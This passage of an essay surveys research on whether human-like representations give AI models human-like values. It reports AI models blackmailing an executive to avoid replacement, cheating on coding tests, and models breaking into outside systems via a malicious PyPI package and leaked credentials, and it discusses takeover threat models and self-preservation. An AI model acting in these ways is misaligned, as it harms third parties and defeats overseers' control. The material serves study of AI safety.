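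| Unrecognisable metamers | Fits less well, since networks without labels have them too | Fits poorly | Fits, since the task left much undetermined |
| Defeats at Go | Ruled out as the main cause | Ruled out as the main cause | Fits, with weak pressure on rare positions |

The defeats at Go are the most useful comparison for the other failures because they show that a sudden failure on unfamiliar input is not enough to identify mimicry. A language model that misjudges a reworded scenario seems to have copied moral opinions without understanding them. KataGo looked equally ignorant when it lost a huge group, but it had hardly any human play to copy. A system that worked out its own solution can fail as badly as a mimic where training left that solution untested.

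The kind of wrong answer a network gives is more informative than the fact that it is wrong. If a network reports a triangle in a picture where people see none, the answer probably comes from human descriptions of a famous figure, since nothing in the picture suggests a triangle. If it reports the usual number of ears on an animal that has a different number, that is weaker evidence of copying, because the network could have learned the usual number from images taken by unattended wildlife cameras.

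Human-like successes on new inputs can be just as ambiguous. Sonnet's answers followed the illusions when Watanabe reversed them. Its visual system may have converged with ours, or it may have learned from text which arrowheads make a line look longer and applied that rule. Watanabe could not rule out the second explanation. Convergence is possible for at least some figures, since some networks trained to predict video, without any text, have reproduced an illusion of motion.

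Cultural differences in perception could help settle the matter. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* notes that people from different cultures can be subject to different illusions. Researchers could train a network on images from one culture and descriptions from another, and see which culture's illusions appear in its output.

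## What human-like representations predict about an AI's values

People who learn that a language model has human-like representations may conclude that it has human-like values. That conclusion combines three claims:

1. The model represents human values. Its internal activity distinguishes honest acts from dishonest ones, for example.
2. Those representations drive its behaviour.
3. They will keep driving its behaviour in new situations.

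Each claim can be true while the next is false. A shop assistant may know that stealing from the till is wrong but refrain only because of the camera. Another may refrain because stealing is wrong, but steal on the first night they are alone in the shop and have an unpaid bill.

The three claims also need different evidence. Probes and similarity scores can support the first. The second needs experiments that change a representation and measure the effect on behaviour. The third needs tests in situations unlike training, since language models that matched people's moral ratings almost perfectly did much worse once researchers reworded the items. Doubts about each claim also add up. Someone who is 95% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 50% sure of the third if both are true should be only 38% sure of all three.

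### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some of the most detailed evidence on the first two claims concerns emotions, which influence what people prefer and how far they will go to get it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about a character who feels it, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, $\bar h_e$, and subtracted the average over all emotions:

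$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}.$$

They then removed the main directions in which activity varied during emotionally neutral dialogues. The result was a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

The vectors form a map much like psychologists' maps of human emotion. The main axis accounts for 26% of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (its *valence*). The second axis accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (its *arousal*). These correlations cover the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the map surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might produce a similar one.

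A test with almost identical sentences is better evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. In the test prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user expressed only relief, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the mood of the words.

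To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile".

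Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI system that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program to pass tests that can't be passed without cheating. The table shows how often it blackmailed the executive or cheated on one of these coding tasks when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

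| | No steering | More "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the coding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

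The effects were more specific than a general shift towards good or bad behaviour. "Happy" and "sad" steering each made blackmail less common. Reducing nervousness made it more common, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Increasing "loving" steering made the model affirm users' false beliefs, and reducing it made the model harsh. People in these emotional states might behave similarly.

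These experiments are good evidence for the second claim, at least for emotion concepts. However, they show the effects of steering with the vectors, which may differ from the vectors' effects in ordinary use. Without steering, "desperate" activity was higher on prompts that led to more blackmail, but the comparison covered only six prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues also expect many other representations to contribute to such complex behaviour.

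The vectors probably come from human text. They respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. Their activity before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training made the model more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "spiteful". The preferences of the pretrained and finished models were also highly correlated, except that the finished model liked harmful tasks less. The model therefore seems to have inherited most of its preferences from pretraining, and post-training changed only a limited part of the set.

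### Whether the model has emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. They also trained a classifier to detect emotions that a character feels but does not show. On dialogues similar to its training data, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods miss. The model can also look back at earlier text, so it may not need to store an emotion continuously.

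The researchers found what they call "functional emotions", which are human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on internal concepts of emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that even this description goes too far. They expect an emotion to involve interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising how the whole system responds to it, though they do not require a body or conscious feeling.

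They credit Claude with some interpretation because it detects emotional significance in context. But it represents each emotion in a consistent way, which human brains do not seem to do. A review that combined brain scans from hundreds of studies found no consistent, specific pattern of active regions for each emotion. A stable "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear.

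One argument is that fear reorganises how a person attends, decides and remembers, whereas Claude's vectors only change what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. The reason given is that each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

The point about consistency fits the study's title, which refers to emotion concepts. The point about fixed structure is less convincing. A transformer's connections are fixed, but the weight it gives each earlier word depends on its current activity. An emotion vector could therefore narrow the model's attention, and researchers could measure whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept sustained changes of this kind as evidence of emotion.

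The apparent lack of a lasting state may matter more for predicting behaviour than whether the vectors count as emotions. Frightened people stay cautious for a while even without reminders of the danger. If a model's caution depends on what the current text makes relevant, the model could stop being cautious as a long task fills the context with other things.

### Knowing values and holding them

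An optimist might expect human-like representations to lead to good values, a possibility that the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth called "alignment by default" in 2020. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and applies to human values, a network that learns to predict the world will represent those values without special effort by its developers. Modest further training might then be enough to make that representation guide the network's behaviour, since reusing an existing concept is easier than building a new one.

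The usual objection is that an AI can know values without holding them. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) summarises this as "the genie knows but doesn't care".

The same training data can also fit several concepts that the network already has. Suppose raters choose between two answers 1,000 times, and prefer the honest one 980 times and a flattering falsehood 20 times. The concept "honest answer" explains 980 of the choices, while "answer that raters like" explains all 1,000. Training would favour the second concept unless the first were much easier for the network to use. A good representation of honesty makes honest behaviour possible, but the feedback also has to favour that representation over similar ones.

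### The argument from alien motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a far more pessimistic view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, reconstructs their central argument as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI wants most would have almost no value for people.
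3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and create what it wants.
4. If we build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will therefore take over and create a world that people would find worthless.

Carlsmith doubts the first premise because AIs learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, so those concepts are available to shape their motives. AI training differs in this way from natural selection, to which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare it. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes but produced people who use contraception. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made it their goal, whereas developers can aim training at concepts that the network already has.

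Joe Carlsmith thinks that people who treat strange AI behaviour as evidence of alien motives should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence against them. In a talk in December 2025, he said that known misconduct by AIs had mostly served recognisable aims, such as finishing a task or surviving, and that no AI had yet reasoned that it should take over because its values were alien to ours. This is some evidence against the idea that AIs have alien motives, but an AI that was scheming would try to hide it, and Carlsmith accepts that developers have to rule out scheming separately.

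He still finds a version of the premise plausible. For example, some of an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat consisted mostly of near-meaningless phrases about watchers and illusions.

His main reply is that alien motives need not lead to catastrophe. He accepts that a slightly wrong goal could lead to a worthless world if an all-powerful system pursued it as hard as possible. But developers only need a system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, not one they would trust to rule the world. Alien motives imply odd behaviour on some inputs, but a disaster requires dangerous behaviour on the inputs the system actually meets. For example, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use on new pictures.

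Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, yet we can often trust both. Small differences matter less when an AI only has to recognise and reject dishonest actions than when it tries to create the best possible world by its own standards.

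How much less they matter depends on how hard the AI searches for alternatives. Suppose its concept of honesty misses one dishonest plan in 1,000. If it considers only a few plans at a time, it will rarely choose a dishonest one. But if it considers a million dishonest ways to make money and looks for any that pass its own test, it will find about 1,000. Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for safe instruction-following. It would also affect an AI with an ordinary human concept of honesty, since a thorough search can find gaps in human moral rules too.

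The third premise also depends on how easy a takeover would be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so that more power would always help. Carlsmith replies that an AI could want more power and still have stronger reasons not to seize it. His reply can be put as a simple formula. The AI attempts a takeover only if

$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S,$$

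where $p$ is the chance of success, $A$ the value it places on the power, $F$ its dislike of failing, $I$ its aversion to the act itself, and $S$ the value of its best harmless option. With invented values of $A=10$, $F=20$, $I=2$ and $S=4$, the left side is 7.7 if success is 99% certain, so the AI attempts the takeover. If the chance of success is 70%, the left side is −1 and it does not. Carlsmith's reply is therefore more reassuring about AIs of intermediate ability, which could easily fail, than about a superintelligence that could not.

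An AI's motives may be human-like and still not be safe. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Developers would at least know what to look for, because pretraining text contains many examples of people with these traits. But no person has had many copies of themselves at work or developers who can rewrite their personality, so human history is a limited guide to how a human-like character would react to being an AI.

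### Two origins of self-preservation

An AI that resists shutdown may be imitating characters who want to live, or it may resist because staying active helps it achieve its goals. The behaviour could look the same in both cases, but each would need different measures to reduce it.

Imitation is plausible because most people in stories want to survive, and fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 often fight their operators. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to write that its goal was to make paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard example of a dangerous goal in discussions of AI takeover, and post-training is unlikely to have rewarded it, so the model almost certainly learned it from text.

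The second origin requires no human text. Suppose a task takes ten hours and the AI has a 10% chance of being shut down in each hour. It will finish with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. If it can prevent shutdown, that probability rises to 1, whatever the task's goal is. The gain is smaller for a one-hour task, where the probability rises from 0.9 to 1. Power, money and access to computers are also useful for many different goals. Systems such as AlphaZero show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from random weights, and this kind of training could also teach an AI to protect itself. If it did, any likeness to human self-preservation would be convergent.

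The table lists predictions and remedies that follow from each origin.

| | Imitation of characters | Usefulness for goals |
|---|---|---|
| When resistance should appear | When the situation resembles a story about a threatened person or machine | When survival or power would help with the task |
| If an equally capable successor will finish the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance should disappear |
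| What should reduce it | Text about AIs that accept shutdown and correction | Shorter-term goals, rewards for stopping when asked, fewer opportunities to resist |

The blackmail experiment contains evidence for both. Steering the model toward "calm" reduced blackmail to zero, although blackmail would have been just as useful to a calm system. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model described its replacement as murder, as a frightened character might. These results fit imitation. But when they reduced "nervous", the model blackmailed more often and coolly explained why this was a good strategy, so blackmail did not require panic.

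The most direct way to test for imitation is to change the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues did this and tested the networks on scenarios that included avoiding shutdown. The network that had learned from stories about well-behaved AIs made far fewer misaligned choices than the others.

Removing most discussion of AI from the training text eliminated less than half of the misaligned choices. The rest could come from the remaining text about AI, from human characters who want to survive, or from reasoning about what is useful. Some may not reflect a motive, because a network that chose at random between the two actions would pick the misaligned one half the time. The scenarios were also short and hypothetical, and they did not test whether reinforcement learning on long tasks would restore self-preservation in a network that had learned from good examples.

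Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to training data, because fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or modified. Carlsmith suggests giving AIs only short-term goals where possible, for example when they monitor other systems, so that survival and power are less useful to them. But some customers will want AIs to pursue results over months or years, and those AIs would need a strong aversion to seizing power as well as good examples to imitate.

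### Reckless pursuit of a task

Some incidents from 2026 show how hard it can be to trace misconduct to one origin. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. Each model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

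In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

In July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

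The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its rate of harmful action stayed at about 45%, so recognising that real people might be affected was not enough to change what it did. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the upload.

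Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it acted against the target fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model's concept of permission could therefore control its behaviour, but without such a reminder it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays. A model can fail to apply a value like this in a new situation if nobody mentions it.

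A reminder could lose its effect within a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in all three incidents it studied in depth.

Parts of this behaviour fit a human persona. People who have invested heavily in a plan also explain away evidence against it. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. A person might also be more candid in private. The internal research model in another incident conceded at least some bias every time researchers asked. But the momentum effect seems less human, because few people would forget a clear prohibition after three steps.

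Other results suggest pressure to complete the task. When researchers gave the internal model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken task eight times, but the command did not work. These models seem to have continued partly because they had no working way to stop. A conscientious human contestant might have wanted to quit too, so this evidence does not rule out a persona.

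Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did not become more common during training, so the training tasks probably did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced it. These findings count against the simplest version of the training-pressure explanation, at least for the biased reasoning. Recklessness could have a different source, since a model that earns reward only for finding the hidden information gains nothing by stopping.

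The evidence fits the idea that training makes the model persistent and that the model learns its excuses from human text, but no experiment has separated the two effects. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained network on impossible tasks, rewarding some copies for stopping and others only for success. If only the second group became reckless, the rewards would be responsible. Researchers could also vary how often the pretraining text depicts people who abandon a plan once it might hurt someone.

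Anthropic, which developed the models, found no sign that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other AIs or tried to hide what they had done. The research organisation METR is conducting an independent investigation. If Anthropic's finding holds, the incidents show that a model can cause harm without pursuing secret alien goals. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.
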